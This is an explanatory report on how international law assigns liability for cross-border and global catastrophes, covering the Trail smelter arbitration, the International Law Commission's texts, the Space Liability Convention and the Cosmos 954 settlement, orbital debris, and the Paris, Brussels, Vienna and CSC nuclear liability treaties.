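# Liability for Global Catastrophe: Can International Agreements Decide Who Pays?

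## What liability between states means and how a global catastrophe strains it

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Within one country, a person who suffers harm can usually sue whoever caused it, and a court can seize the loser's property if they refuse to pay. Both steps are uncertain between countries. No court has automatic authority over states, and under the rule of state immunity, one state's courts generally may not hear claims against another. Governments have therefore tried to settle in advance who pays when harm crosses a border, through separate agreements for satellites, nuclear power, oil tankers and hazardous waste. Scholars have proposed similar schemes for solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) and artificial intelligence.

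The question is hardest for a global catastrophe, meaning harm so large and widespread that most states are victims and national means of compensation fail. Most of the existing legal ideas come from far smaller events, and the usual starting point is a dispute over sulphur fumes in a farming district of about 1,100 people.

### The smelter at Trail

Trail, British Columbia, is on the Columbia River, about seven miles from the border with Washington State. A smelter had stood there since 1896, and the Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada ran it from 1906. In 1925 and 1927 the company built two 409-foot stacks and began to smelt much more zinc and lead. Sulphur emissions rose from about 4,700 tons a month in 1924 to 9,000 in 1926 and nearly 10,000 by 1930. The fumes drifted down the valley onto American farms and forest. According to the record of the arbitration, the United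 Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), a farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926.

For about two years the company handled the matter privately. It investigated, concluded that its fumes were doing damage, and paid some farmers. In August 1928 the landowners formed a Citizens' Protective Association, whose members could settle only if a majority of its board agreed. The private payments stopped, though the arbitrators took no position on whether the association was the reason.

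By then the two governments had sent the dispute to the International Joint Commission, a standing US–Canadian body, which in 1931 put all damage up to the start of 1932 at $350,000. It allowed nothing for the county's lost taxes or local businessmen's lost trade, and it recommended putting the money into a trust fund for the victims, according to a United Nations reprint of its report. The fumes continued, and in 1935 the governments signed a convention under which Canada would "cause to be paid" the $350,000, which did not specify whose money it would be. Three arbitrators were to decide whether damage had continued after 1931, what Canada owed for it, and how the smelter should run in future.

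In 1938 the tribunal awarded another $78,000 for the period up to October 1937, including $16,000 for timberland. This brought the total compensation for some twelve years of damage to $428,000. The tribunal rejected claims for livestock and for property in the town of Northport because the United States had not proved that the fumes harmed them. It also rejected claims for shopkeepers whose customers had grown poorer, calling their loss "too indirect, remote, and uncertain." The United States could not recover the cost of its investigations either.

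The *Trail smelter case* became famous for a passage in the final award of March 1941, in which the tribunal held that a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that injures another state's territory by fumes, when the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence is "clear and convincing". The arbitrators knew of no earlier international ruling on air pollution, so they drew on the US Supreme Court's decisions in disputes between American states, including Georgia's suit against two copper smelters in Tennessee.

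They then held Canada responsible for the conduct of a private company and put the smelter under detailed controls. For example, the smelter had to cut its emissions if a recorder downriver measured 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two twenty-minute periods in the growing season and the wind was unfavourable. Canada would owe an indemnity for any later damage even if the smelter obeyed every control. That comes close to strict liability, which requires proof of causation and damage but not of fault. However, Canada would owe the money only if the two governments first agreed on how to deal with the claims.

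One objection to relying on the case, listed in teaching notes from ILSA, the International Law Students Association, is that Canada had already accepted liability in the 1935 convention, so the tribunal hardly needed a general principle to reach its result. The objection has some force, since the tribunal noted that Canada had assumed responsibility by treaty. But the tribunal also wrote that Canada's duty existed apart from the convention, and Canada had not disputed the underlying principle. The case is decent evidence for the rule, but it doesn't show that a state will submit to judgment when it has not agreed to.

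### How the award became the no-harm rule

The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law, traces the rule's later history in the commentary to its *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006). In 1949 the International Court of Justice decided the Corfu Channel case, in which British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. It held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. In 1972 governments adopted the Stockholm Declaration, whose Principle 21 pairs a state's right to exploit its own resources with a responsibility to prevent environmental damage beyond its borders. The principle extends the rule beyond neighbouring states to areas that belong to no state, such as the high seas.

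Such declarations do not bind anyone by themselves. But states repeated the principle at Rio in 1992, and the International Court of Justice has since treated it as custom, which binds states because they accept it as law in practice. In 2025 the court applied it to the climate. Lawyers now call it the no-harm rule. It requires states to prevent significant harm to other states and to areas beyond national jurisdiction. In the Commission's usage, "significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious.

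Despite its name, the rule requires states to exercise due diligence, a standard of care for their conduct, rather than to guarantee that no harm will occur. A state that properly licensed and inspected a plant has not broken the rule if the plant explodes anyway.

### One accident under four rules

An invented accident shows how much this matters. A tank at a private chemical works bursts in a country called Upland. Solvent flows down a river into Lowland, where it destroys a fishery and shuts a city's waterworks, causing $200 million in losses. In one version, a weld had a hidden flaw that no ordinary inspection would have found, and Upland had inspected the plant every year. In the other, the tank was visibly corroded, the company ignored it, and no inspector had visited for six years.

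Lowland's government could invoke *state responsibility*, the duty of a state to make good the harm caused by its breach of an international obligation. It would have to show that Upland failed to exercise due diligence. If it succeeded, Upland's reparation would have to wipe out, as far as possible, all the consequences of the illegal act, under the standard the world court of the time set in the Chorzów Factory case of the 1920s.

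Under *state liability*, Upland would have to pay even though the activity was lawful and Upland had breached no obligation. Horton, Parker and Keith (2015), in *Liability for Solar Geoengineering*, found only one treaty that rests entirely on this idea, the 1972 convention on damage from space objects. They add that states settle such claims by negotiation, mediation or arbitration and that nobody can enforce the outcome, so collecting the money depends on politics.

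Under a *civil liability treaty*, the fishermen and the city sue the company, not Upland's government. They sue in a national court, under rules that all the treaty's members share, and the members promise to enforce each other's judgments. Liability is usually strict. Most such treaties direct all claims to one party, normally the operator, even if others contributed to the harm (channelling). Many also limit how much that party must pay for one event (a liability cap).

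If no treaty applies, the fishermen can rely only on ordinary national law. In many countries, they would have to prove *fault*, meaning that the company caused the damage and was careless. This is difficult for outsiders because, as the International Law Commission observed, industries keep the workings of complex technology secret, and a claimant would need to understand them to prove negligence.

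| Rule | Who pays | Hidden flaw, yearly inspections | Visible corrosion, no inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility (due diligence) | Upland | Nothing | $200 million |
| State liability (strict) | Upland | $200 million | $200 million |
| Civil liability treaty (strict, cap of $80 million) | The company | $80 million | $80 million, or up to $200 million if fault lifts the cap |
| National law (fault) | The company | Nothing | $200 million, if the claimants can prove carelessness and the company has the money |

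The third column matters most here. When everyone has been reasonably careful, the two rules that depend on somebody's failure give the victims nothing.

### What the International Law Commission decided

The Commission dealt with these questions in three texts. Its 2001 articles on state responsibility cover breaches of every kind of international obligation and, above all, require the responsible state to make full reparation. A private company's acts do not normally count as the state's own, so a claim against the state over a company's industrial accident has to be based on the state's failure to supervise the company.

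The second text, *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), sets out some of what that supervision involves. It covers lawful activities that risk causing significant physical harm across a border, including those with a low probability of disastrous harm. It does not cover harm caused through trade or monetary policy. A state should require authorisation and an assessment of effects abroad before such an activity begins, and should then keep monitoring it. The Commission recommended that governments turn these articles into a treaty, as the UN General Assembly's *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006) notes.

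The 2006 principles address the case in the table's third column, where the state did its duty and the accident happened anyway. Under Principle 4, the state of origin should ensure "prompt and adequate compensation". It should make the operator liable without proof of fault, require the operator to hold insurance or other financial security and, where appropriate, require an industry fund. If these measures fall short, the state "should also ensure that additional financial resources are made available". Each of these layers of funding is a compensation tier, which pays once the layer below is exhausted.

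The Commission gave several reasons for starting with the operator: whoever creates a high risk for profit should bear its cost, the party in control at the time can best manage the danger, and strict liability means victims don't have to prove fault. It also relied on the polluter-pays principle, which holds that the price of an activity should include the damage it does, but it conceded that an arbitral tribunal had refused in 2004 to treat that principle as part of general international law.

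The state has only a weak duty to see that any shortfall is covered. The Commission wrote in its commentary that the state "is not necessarily obliged to pay such compensation" itself, and the whole text is non-binding. The principles therefore create no firm *residual liability*, which is a duty to pay what remains when the party that would pay first cannot pay or is not liable. In the invented case, if the company pays $80 million, Upland ought to see that more money is available for the other $120 million, but if Upland does not, Lowland has no claim under the principles.

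The Commission left the state's own liability out of its 2006 principles partly because it assumed that the state of origin had met all its duties of prevention. A state that had not would face a claim under state responsibility. The Commission also noted that governments had accepted state liability essentially for outer space only, and it expected non-binding principles to win wider acceptance than a text that forced countries to harmonise their laws. Under an earlier United Nations draft from the same project, a state's freedom to carry out risky but lawful activities could itself give rise to liability for compensation, and the victim was not to bear the entire loss. The 2006 principles kept the concern for the victim, but according to the commentary, "adequate" compensation may be less than full, so long as it is neither arbitrary nor grossly out of proportion to the damage.

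The Commission also excluded damage to the global commons, such as the high seas and the atmosphere. It decided that this damage raised different issues and left it for separate treatment.

### When nearly everyone is a victim

Liability is meant to compensate victims, to deter accidents by making firms expect to pay for them, and to do justice between the people who gain from a risk and the people who suffer from it. These aims can conflict even in ordinary cases. Insurance, for example, ensures there is money for victims, but a fully insured firm has less to fear from an accident unless its insurer monitors it closely. A global catastrophe undermines all three aims, starting with compensation.

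Causation was hard to establish even in Trail, which was about as easy as a pollution case gets, with one large smelter, one valley and automatic sulphur recorders on both sides of the border. The tribunal could not tell how far the fumes, rather than repeated fires and logging, were keeping the forest from growing back. Causation is far harder to establish when the harm has thousands of sources in a hundred countries. The standard legal answer is joint and several liability, under which a claimant may collect the whole sum from any one contributor and leave the contributors to divide the bill. The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2020), drafted by a group of legal scholars, raise this as a possibility between states. It would help victims a great deal, but it would also expose the richest contributor to the entire claim, which gives rich states a strong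 reason not to agree to it beforehand.

The number of victims is another problem. Under the no-harm rule, a state that has suffered a measurable loss on its territory claims against the state where the harm originated. If the damage is to the atmosphere or the oceans, it is unclear who may claim and for how much. If every country suffers, the source country is also a victim, and about 190 governments are competing for its assets.

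Those assets are also most of what would be available for compensation. Insurance and compensation funds work by spreading a loss from the few who suffered it to the many who did not. After a global catastrophe, no large unharmed group would be left to pay, so compensation would become a transfer from some victims to others. Insurers would also struggle to price cover before the event. The International Law Commission noted that cover depends on estimating the probability, type and number of claims, and there are no statistics for a disaster that has never happened.

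Liability also depends on working courts. Litigation over the *Amoco Cadiz*, a supertanker that spilled its oil off Brittany in 1978, took 13 years even with functioning French and American legal systems. A catastrophe that put courts, banks and land registries out of action would leave claimants with rights they couldn't enforce. A parametric payout, which follows automatically from a measured event such as rainfall or deaths and needs no proof of loss or cause, could avoid some of the litigation, but it would still need a solvent payer.

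Finally, some claimants would be dead and others would never be born. The Chorzów standard, which requires restoring the situation that would have existed without the wrong, cannot be applied to a dead person whose heirs are also dead. The Trail tribunal faced a problem similar to that of the unborn when the United States sought compensation for forest that had failed to reproduce. The tribunal refused any award for seedlings that might have grown from trees the fumes killed in 1931, because it found the claim too speculative. The Commission's 2006 definition of a victim, a person or state "that suffers damage", does not obviously cover people whom the accident prevents from being born.

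The case for liability therefore rests more on deterrence, which works before the event and does not depend on the victims surviving. But a firm will be deterred only if it expects to pay in proportion to the harm.

### A firm worth less than the damage it can do

Suppose a firm worth $50 billion runs an activity with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of doing $5 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $5 billion a year. But the firm cannot lose more than the $50 billion it owns, so its expected liability is $50 million a year.

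Now suppose a precaution would halve the risk, to 1 in 2,000. It would be worth $2.5 billion a year to the world but only $25 million a year to the firm. If it costs $100 million a year, the benefit to the world far exceeds the cost, but a firm that looks only at its legal exposure should turn it down. This is called the judgment-proof problem: liability only weakly deters a party whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause.

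In general, if a firm has assets *A* and could cause harm *H*, a precaution that lowers the yearly probability of disaster by *d* is worth *d* × *H* to the world and *d* × min(*A*, *H*) to the firm. When *H* exceeds *A*, the firm gains only *A*/*H* of the benefit, which is one hundredth in this example, whatever the probability of disaster.

A firm has even less reason to take precautions that limit the size of a disaster. A containment plan that cut the harm from $5 trillion to $2.5 trillion, at unchanged odds, would also be worth $2.5 billion a year to the world, but it would be worth nothing to the firm because either disaster would bankrupt it. Strict liability makes a court more likely to find against the firm, but it does not close this gap because it does not increase what the firm can pay. The International Law Commission remarked that strict liability is generally assumed to improve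 the management of risk, but that the assumption "may not always hold up".

A real firm may well spend more than the calculated $25 million, because its managers also fear disgrace, prison, the loss of their company and the harm the catastrophe would do to them. But the calculation also assumes that claimants always win. If they had only a one-in-four chance of proving the cause, the precaution's value to the firm would drop to $6.25 million. The calculation measures what liability adds to a firm's other motives, which is little for a harm of this size.

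Compulsory insurance helps up to a point. If the law required the firm to carry $500 billion of cover, an insurer that charged exactly the expected loss would set the premium at $500 million a year and reduce it by $250 million if the firm took the precaution. The firm would then take the precaution if it cost $100 million, but would still refuse if it cost $1 billion, even though the world would gain in both cases. The example also assumes that somebody is willing to sell $500 billion of cover against an unprecedented event.

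That leaves the state. A government that had to pay whatever the firm could not would have a reason to require the precaution, and unlike an insurer, it could do so by law. This is the economic case for a binding residual duty, which the Commission left out. The duty is limited by what the government can pay, and $5 trillion is more than the yearly output of all but a few national economies.

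## Falling satellites and the Space Liability Convention

Governments have accepted a binding duty to pay for damage from falling space objects, the kind of duty that the International Law Commission left out of its 2006 principles. Under the United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), the state that launches a rocket or satellite must pay for the harm it does on the ground, even if nobody was careless and a private company owned it. By 2021, 98 states had ratified the Convention. Only Canada is known to have made a claim under it.

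### What the treaty promises

Article II makes a launching state "absolutely liable", a strong form of strict liability, for damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight. The state can reduce what it owes only by showing that the claimant's side caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence, and it loses that defence if its own space activity broke international law. According to *Closing Liability Loophole*, an article on conflict in space, the launching state is liable even if someone else hacked the satellite and took control of it.

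The rule for damage in space is much weaker. If one state's satellite hits another's, Article III makes the first state liable only if it or people it is responsible for were at fault. Hertzfeld (2010), in *Fault Liability for Third Party Damage in Space*, explains that the drafters thought of space as vast and almost empty, regarded collisions in orbit as a "non-issue", and applied the ordinary rule for accidents between two vehicles.

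A country is a launching state if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If Brazil paid an American company to launch a satellite from French Guiana, then Brazil, the United States and France could all qualify. Their liability would be joint and several, so a victim state could claim the whole sum from any one of them.

Governments are also responsible for private space companies. Hertzfeld traces this to a compromise in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. The Soviet Union wanted to keep private companies out of space and the United States wanted to let them in, so they agreed that states would be responsible for whatever their companies did there. He knows of no other private industry whose liabilities states have formally taken on.

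The Convention does not cap liability, and Article XII essentially adopts the Chorzów standard of full reparation. The Convention does not require insurance or a compensation fund, so the launching state pays from its treasury unless national law shifts the cost to the operator.

Only states can claim compensation under the Space Liability Convention, and they must claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage or of identifying the launching state. If a year of talks fails to settle the claim, either side can demand a three-member Claims Commission. The other side can't block it by refusing to appoint a member, because the chairman may then decide alone. But the award is binding only if both sides have agreed that it will be. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith. *Outer Space, Liability for Damage* (Pedrazzi 2008) calls this settlement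 procedure the treaty's main flaw.

### The crash of Cosmos 954

In September 1977, the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a military reconnaissance satellite with a uranium-fuelled nuclear reactor. Within weeks it was behaving abnormally. On 24 January 1978 it re-entered the atmosphere off Canada's west coast and broke up, scattering radioactive debris over the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Galloway (1979), in *Nuclear Powered Satellites*, compared the affected area to the size of Austria.

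The Soviet government had given Canada no warning. Its ambassador said later that day that it had expected the reactor to burn up, and that any surviving parts might have fallen near the Aleutian Islands. He offered to send specialists. Canada declined and asked for details of the reactor, which it received only in March and May, according to the statement of claim in the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981).

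Canada's armed forces and its nuclear regulator searched by air and on the ground until October, with a break for the spring thaw. All but two of the fragments they recovered were radioactive, and some were radioactive enough to kill. The origin was never in doubt, because one fragment had Cyrillic lettering and Soviet officials admitted that the debris was theirs.

It was less clear whether Canada had suffered "damage", which the Convention defines as death, injury, impaired health, or loss of or damage to property. The satellite had hurt nobody and hit no buildings. Canada argued that radioactive debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use, and that it had a legal duty to limit the harm by searching for the debris and cleaning it up. It also argued that the satellite's intrusion violated its sovereignty, and that absolute liability for very risky activities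 had become a general principle of law. In *After the Fall*, Schwartz and Berlin (1982) found the argument from mere trespass extremely weak. They also thought the Soviet Union could have argued, probably correctly, that the Convention replaced general international law on the subject.

Canada filed its claim on 23 January 1979, a day before the anniversary of the crash. Talks began a year later and took three rounds. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million in "full and final settlement", without acknowledging any liability under the Convention.

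| | Canada's costs | Included in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| January to April 1978 | C$12.05 million | C$4.41 million |
| April to October 1978 | C$1.92 million | C$1.63 million |
| Total | C$13.97 million | C$6.04 million |
| Soviet payment | | C$3 million |

Most of the gap between what Canada spent and what the Soviet Union paid came from Canada's decision to claim less. It claimed only its extra costs, leaving out the staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway. Schwartz and Berlin note that it also left out interest and about $3 million worth of American help. The Soviet Union paid about half the claim, or 21% of what Canada had spent.

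The settlement gives no reasons, so it is unclear how much of the discount came from the doubtful definition of damage and how much from the lack of a binding tribunal. Both weakened Canada's position. If Canada had rejected the offer, its next step under the treaty would have been a commission whose award Moscow could decline to follow. In 1992 the UN General Assembly addressed the definition in non-binding principles, under which compensation for accidents with nuclear-powered satellites should include search and clean-up costs, but it left the procedure unchanged.

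Still, the Soviet Union paid a member of a rival alliance about three years after the crash, without a court order, for an accident that had injured nobody. That is real evidence that state liability can work. But C$3 million was trivial for a superpower, so the case is only weak evidence that a state would pay a claim in the billions.

### Why governments accepted it

In a January 1970 resolution, the UN General Assembly expressed its "deepest dissatisfaction" that negotiators had still not finished the treaty after six years. But several features of spaceflight at the time made unlimited state liability easier to accept.

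Only about half a dozen countries could put a satellite into orbit, and every other country gained protection while giving up almost nothing. Governments ran nearly all the launches, so they were mostly promising to pay for their own conduct and had no large private industry lobbying against them. The objects were also fairly easy to trace. The Soviet Union, for example, had reported the launch of Cosmos 954 to the United Nations two months before it crashed, and a 1975 treaty required its parties to register the objects they launched.

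The expected losses were also small. Schwartz and Berlin cite a 1979 newspaper report of at least 45 earlier cases in which one country's space debris had landed in another. The only known casualty was a Cuban cow. Before the American space station Skylab fell in 1979, a NASA lawyer promised that the United States would pay for any damage. The debris landed in the Australian desert, and Australia never claimed compensation. With so few past losses, a launching state risked little by promising unlimited compensation, and it could always refuse to be bound by an award.

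### Debris on the ground since 2024

Private companies now launch far more often, and several recent falls have tested the arrangement in a small way.

In 2024, part of a battery pallet from the International Space Station went through the roof and two floors of a house in Florida (Brown, 2026, *In 2024, a piece of a 5,800-pound battery pallet*). Article VII of the Convention excludes damage to a launching state's own nationals, so the family could bring a claim against the American government only under American law. The same year, debris fell on farmland in Saskatchewan (Taylor Wessing, *From orbit to courtroom*).

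A rocket ring weighing about 1,000 pounds landed in a Kenyan village at the end of December 2024. The first reports, including Connecticut Public's *Who is responsible when man-made debris falls from space and injures someone?* (2025), mentioned no damage. By July 2026, villagers with cracked homes still had no clear way to get compensation, according to a *New York Times* story summarised in the Maxwell School's *O'Keefe Quoted in New York Times Article on Space Debris* (2026).

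In February 2025 a tank from a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket fell behind a warehouse in Poland and damaged electrical equipment. The equipment's owner could not claim under the Convention himself. Universe Today's *When Space Junk Comes Home* explains that Poland would have had to claim from the United States on his behalf, and could have chosen not to.

It can also be hard to learn where debris fell. *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* (Vogell and Philip, 2026) reports that after a SpaceX Starship exploded over the Caribbean in 2025, the company used tourists' videos to help track the pieces, and the American regulator refused to release information that would show where they landed. *Mexico challenges SpaceX airspace use as debris hits coast* (YAC News, November 2026) reports that Starship debris had reached a turtle-nesting beach in Mexico, and that the Mexican government might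 seek to have the Texas launch site moved.

None of these incidents appears to have led to a claim under the Convention. Stanford Law School's *Who Takes Out the Trash in Space?* (August 2025) still counted Cosmos 954 as the Convention's only successful use. A government has little reason to open a diplomatic dispute over a damaged warehouse, so victims tend to bear small losses themselves.

Some states are filling that gap with national law. Italy's 2025 space law lets Italians claim compensation from their own government even if it never pursues the launching state. Other laws determine how much of a treaty payment the operator must bear. According to *New Avenues of Space Sustainability* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2026), the United States requires launch companies to carry about $500 million of insurance, or as much as insurers will sell, and indemnifies them for claims above that, up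 to $1.5 billion adjusted for inflation. Estonia's cabinet backed a stricter bill in November 2026. *Satellite Damage Beyond Insurance* (Teige, 2026) reports that the bill would let the state recover an entire treaty payment from the operator, even one that was not at fault. This would give the operator a stronger reason to be careful, but only up to the value of its assets.

### A collision that closes an orbit

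The worst plausible accident in orbit is a chain reaction in which two objects collide, their fragments hit other objects, and the debris multiplies until a whole band of orbits is too dangerous to use. This is known as the Kessler syndrome, after the NASA scientist Donald Kessler, and it may already have begun slowly. Turnock (2026) reports in *From debris mitigation to orbital sustainability* that the European Space Agency has concluded debris would keep increasing even if nobody launched anything again.

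Suppose a dead rocket stage launched by country A hits a working satellite from country B. Three years later, a fragment destroys country C's weather satellite. More collisions follow, and after 20 years every country has abandoned the orbit.

Because the damage was in space, C must prove that A or B was at fault. But as Dennerley notes in *State liability for space object collisions*, the Convention neither defines fault nor sets a standard of care. A left its rocket in orbit, but no treaty required A to remove it, and the UN's guidelines on debris are voluntary. B might have been able to move out of the way. However, Chen and colleagues report that SpaceX's Starlink satellites made 148,696 avoidance manoeuvres in six months of 2025. Operators constantly have to judge which risks are worth avoiding, so one wrong call is not obviously careless. Chatzipanagiotis (2020) argues in *Whose Fault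 Is It?* that autonomous spacecraft will make fault even harder to establish. National rules may eventually supply a standard, such as the United States' requirement since 2024 that many satellites in low orbit come down within five years of finishing their mission. But a new rule doesn't make it negligent to have abandoned a rocket in 1985.

Causation is harder still. Surveillance networks track about 47,000 objects, but the European Space Agency estimates from its model that there are about 1.5 million pieces between 1 and 10 centimetres. Most of these are too small to track but large enough to wreck a satellite. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Limits of Liability* (2026) proposes that claimants should only have to show that their account is more likely than not, and cites Trail as a precedent for flexibility about scientific proof. Trail is an awkward precedent because its best-known passage requires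 "clear and convincing" evidence. Even a lower standard wouldn't help much if nobody knows which object the fragment came from.

Even a perfect record of every fragment would not settle liability, because the Convention does not define "caused by", as Kerr points out in *Liability for space debris collisions and the Kessler Syndrome (part 1)*. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. In a crowded orbit that was already deteriorating, the defendant could reply that another collision would have started the chain of collisions a few years later.

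Insurance covered the loss of the Spanish military satellite SpainSat NG II, and the Convention played no part. In January 2026 its operator's majority owner, Indra, wrote the satellite off after blaming an impact by a "space particle", which *Indra Group writes off damaged SpainSat NG 2* describes as millimetre-sized and weighing a few grams. Nobody has publicly linked the particle to any country's launch, or even established that it was man-made. The owners did not need to, because they had insured the satellite for around $400 million, according to Kratos' *SpainSat NG 2 launched in Oct suffers anomaly ascribed to space particle*. But insurers could not absorb the loss of hundreds of satellites so easily.

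The definition of damage excludes most of the harm that would follow if debris closed an orbit. C could claim for its destroyed satellite, but not obviously for fuel spent avoiding debris, satellites it can no longer launch, or worse weather forecasts, because none of these is a death, an injury or physical damage to property. If an ambulance got lost without satellite navigation and the patient died, C might argue that this was loss of life on the Earth's surface, for which liability is absolute. But Pedrazzi thinks the causal link must be sufficiently direct, and this one has many steps. The orbit belongs to no state, so the treaty gives nobody a claim for its loss.

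Hertzfeld proposes extending absolute liability to debris that damages uninvolved satellites. C would then not have to prove fault, but would still have to trace the fragment to a launching state. Chen and colleagues suggest, among other things, deposits tied to the disposal of satellites. A deposit that an operator gets back only when its satellite comes down would not require tracing fragments, because anyone can check whether the satellite is still in orbit.

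Neither measure deals with the rockets and satellites already drifting in orbit. Somebody would have to remove them, and a botched removal could create more fragments and a new dispute over who pays. EconoTimes' *UK Publishes Summary of UK-New Zealand Satellite-Servicing Liability Framework* reports that on 4 December 2026 the UK Space Agency published a summary of an arrangement with New Zealand on dividing responsibility for joint removal missions. The arrangement is not binding, and it leaves insurance to a separate agreement for each mission.

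## Nuclear accidents and the limits on what operators pay

Under the nuclear liability treaties, the company that runs a reactor pays for the damage from an accident, usually up to a fixed sum, and some governments add limited amounts of public money. By contrast, a state that launches a satellite owes the full cost of whatever its rocket destroys on the ground. The nuclear agreements are civil liability treaties, so victims don't need their own government to take up the case. The two worst accidents so far, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, happened in countries that belonged to none of the treaties.

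### The bargain

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build reactors. Manufacturers and electricity companies were unwilling to risk bankruptcy over a single accident, and American insurers together offered only about $60 million of cover, the most they were prepared to lose. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which added $500 million of government money and ruled out claims above the combined total. *Senate Report 109-99* describes the later version of the deal, under which owners must fund compensation and "in exchange, their liability will be limited to capped amounts".

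Western European governments made a similar bargain in the Paris Convention of 1960, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 made one available to the rest of the world. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Unofficial Consolidated Texts of the Paris and Brussels Supplementary Conventions as Amended* (2005) contains the version of the Paris text now in force.

Under the Paris Convention, the operator is strictly liable and is almost the only party a victim can sue. If a carelessly made pump causes an accident, its manufacturer owes the victims nothing, and the operator can recover money from the manufacturer only if their contract allows it.

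In return, a member may cap the operator's liability, but the cap must be at least €700 million for an ordinary power reactor. The operator must hold insurance or other financial security for that amount. Claimants must bring claims for death or injury within 30 years of the accident and other claims within 10. Only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear these claims, and that country must choose a single court to do so. Other members must enforce its judgments without reopening the case. A member that is sued cannot plead state immunity, except to stop the seizure of its property.

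Channelling makes insurance easier to buy, because insurers can put all their capacity into one policy instead of covering the same accident separately for the operator, the builder and the suppliers. Having a single court hear all the claims prevents the first claimants from using up the fund before others are heard. But a Norwegian farmer harmed by a French reactor has to sue in France, and it is generally too late to claim for a cancer that appears 31 years after the accident. The operator also owes nothing for an accident directly caused by armed conflict. The Vienna Convention has the same exception, which matters for Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russia has occupied since 2022.

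### American owners pay for each other's accidents

The American scheme has since replaced the government's $500 million with money from the industry. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year. If an accident costs more than that, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. These contributions are called retrospective premiums because owners pay them only after an accident.

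With 95 reactors in the scheme, the premiums come to about $15 billion. A court can add a surcharge of 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor, which brings the total, including insurance, to about $16.3 billion. Beyond that, Congress has promised only to decide whether more relief is needed.

The money would also arrive slowly. In 2005, each reactor had to pay at most $10 million a year, according to the Senate report. The limit is now about $25 million a year, so collecting the full premiums would take more than six years.

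The scheme's largest test was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. They paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half the insurance then available. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. No accident has triggered the retrospective premiums.

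Sharing the cost of an accident gives reactor owners a reason to monitor one another's safety, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers similar pooling for harm that AI causes across borders. But the incentive is poorly targeted. The assessments fall equally on all reactors (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so an owner whose carelessness caused the accident pays no more per reactor than the others. That owner also loses its own plant, which is probably the bigger deterrent.

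### How a claim climbs the European tiers

Thirteen members of the Paris Convention also belong to the Brussels Supplementary Convention of 1963, which adds public money. Suppose a reactor accident in one of these thirteen countries causes €2 billion of damage, all of it within the group.

The operator's insurers pay the first €700 million. If the policy falls short, the country where the reactor stands must make up the difference, up to a ceiling. States have therefore accepted a binding residual liability for nuclear accidents.

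The same country's treasury pays the next €500 million. Once compensation reaches €1.2 billion, all the members together contribute another €300 million. They split 35% of this amount according to economic output and 65% according to the thermal power of their reactors. A member with a fifth of the group's output would pay €21 million if it had no reactors and €151 million if it had two-thirds of the group's reactor power.

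That makes €1.5 billion, all of which victims can reach through one claim. If the country caps its operators' liability at €700 million, nobody has to pay the remaining €500 million in claims. The country may then set fair rules for dividing the €1.5 billion, and a proportional split would give each claimant 75 cents per euro claimed. If the country has no cap, victims can also pursue the operator's remaining assets.

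Victims in countries that have not joined the treaties get less compensation. Ireland belongs to neither treaty and has no reactors. After an accident in Britain, Irish farmers could claim a share of the first €700 million, but the treaties would not entitle them to the public money above it.

Governments agreed on these sums in 2004, but they took effect only in 2022. An older text of the Brussels Convention, kept by the University of Oregon, provides compensation only up to 300 million special drawing rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit worth about $1.36. Nobody has ever drawn on the public layers. OECD NEA's *Contracting Parties to the Paris Convention review implementation and nuclear liability issues* reports that members were still using hypothetical scenarios in 2026 to work out how to monitor when the first two layers run out.

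### The worldwide treaties

The minimums elsewhere are lower. WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), from an industry body for nuclear transport, gives the operator's minimum under the original Vienna Convention as $5 million in gold at its 1963 price. Gold was then $35 an ounce, so the minimum equals about 143,000 ounces. This much gold was worth roughly $50 million in 1986 and would be worth over $570 million at $4,000 an ounce, a price gold passed in 2025. A revised Vienna Convention, adopted in 1997, replaced the gold formula with 300 million SDR, or about $410 million. Neither version has an international fund.

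The Paris and Vienna systems were also separate at first, so a victim in a country that belonged to one could not rely on the other. The 1988 Joint Protocol adds no money, but it extends each treaty's benefits to victims in countries that have joined the other, provided the operator's country and the victim's country have both joined the protocol.

The Convention on Supplementary Compensation (CSC), also adopted in 1997, was meant to bring all countries into one system, including those like the United States that belonged to neither existing one. The text published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, 2025) requires the country where the reactor stands to ensure that 300 million SDR is available. If that runs out, all members contribute to an international fund, half of which is reserved for damage outside that country.

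Each member contributes 300 SDR per megawatt of its reactors' thermal power, and members add another 10%, split according to their United Nations dues. If their reactors totalled 625,000 megawatts, the fund would hold up to about 206 million SDR, or $280 million. For an accident in the United States, the regulator estimates that the CSC would provide at most about $57 million, which would add less than 1% to the domestic pool of $16 billion. The benefit for a country with a large pool of its own is mostly legal, because members agree on which court hears the claims and suppliers know that they won't face lawsuits in other members' courts.

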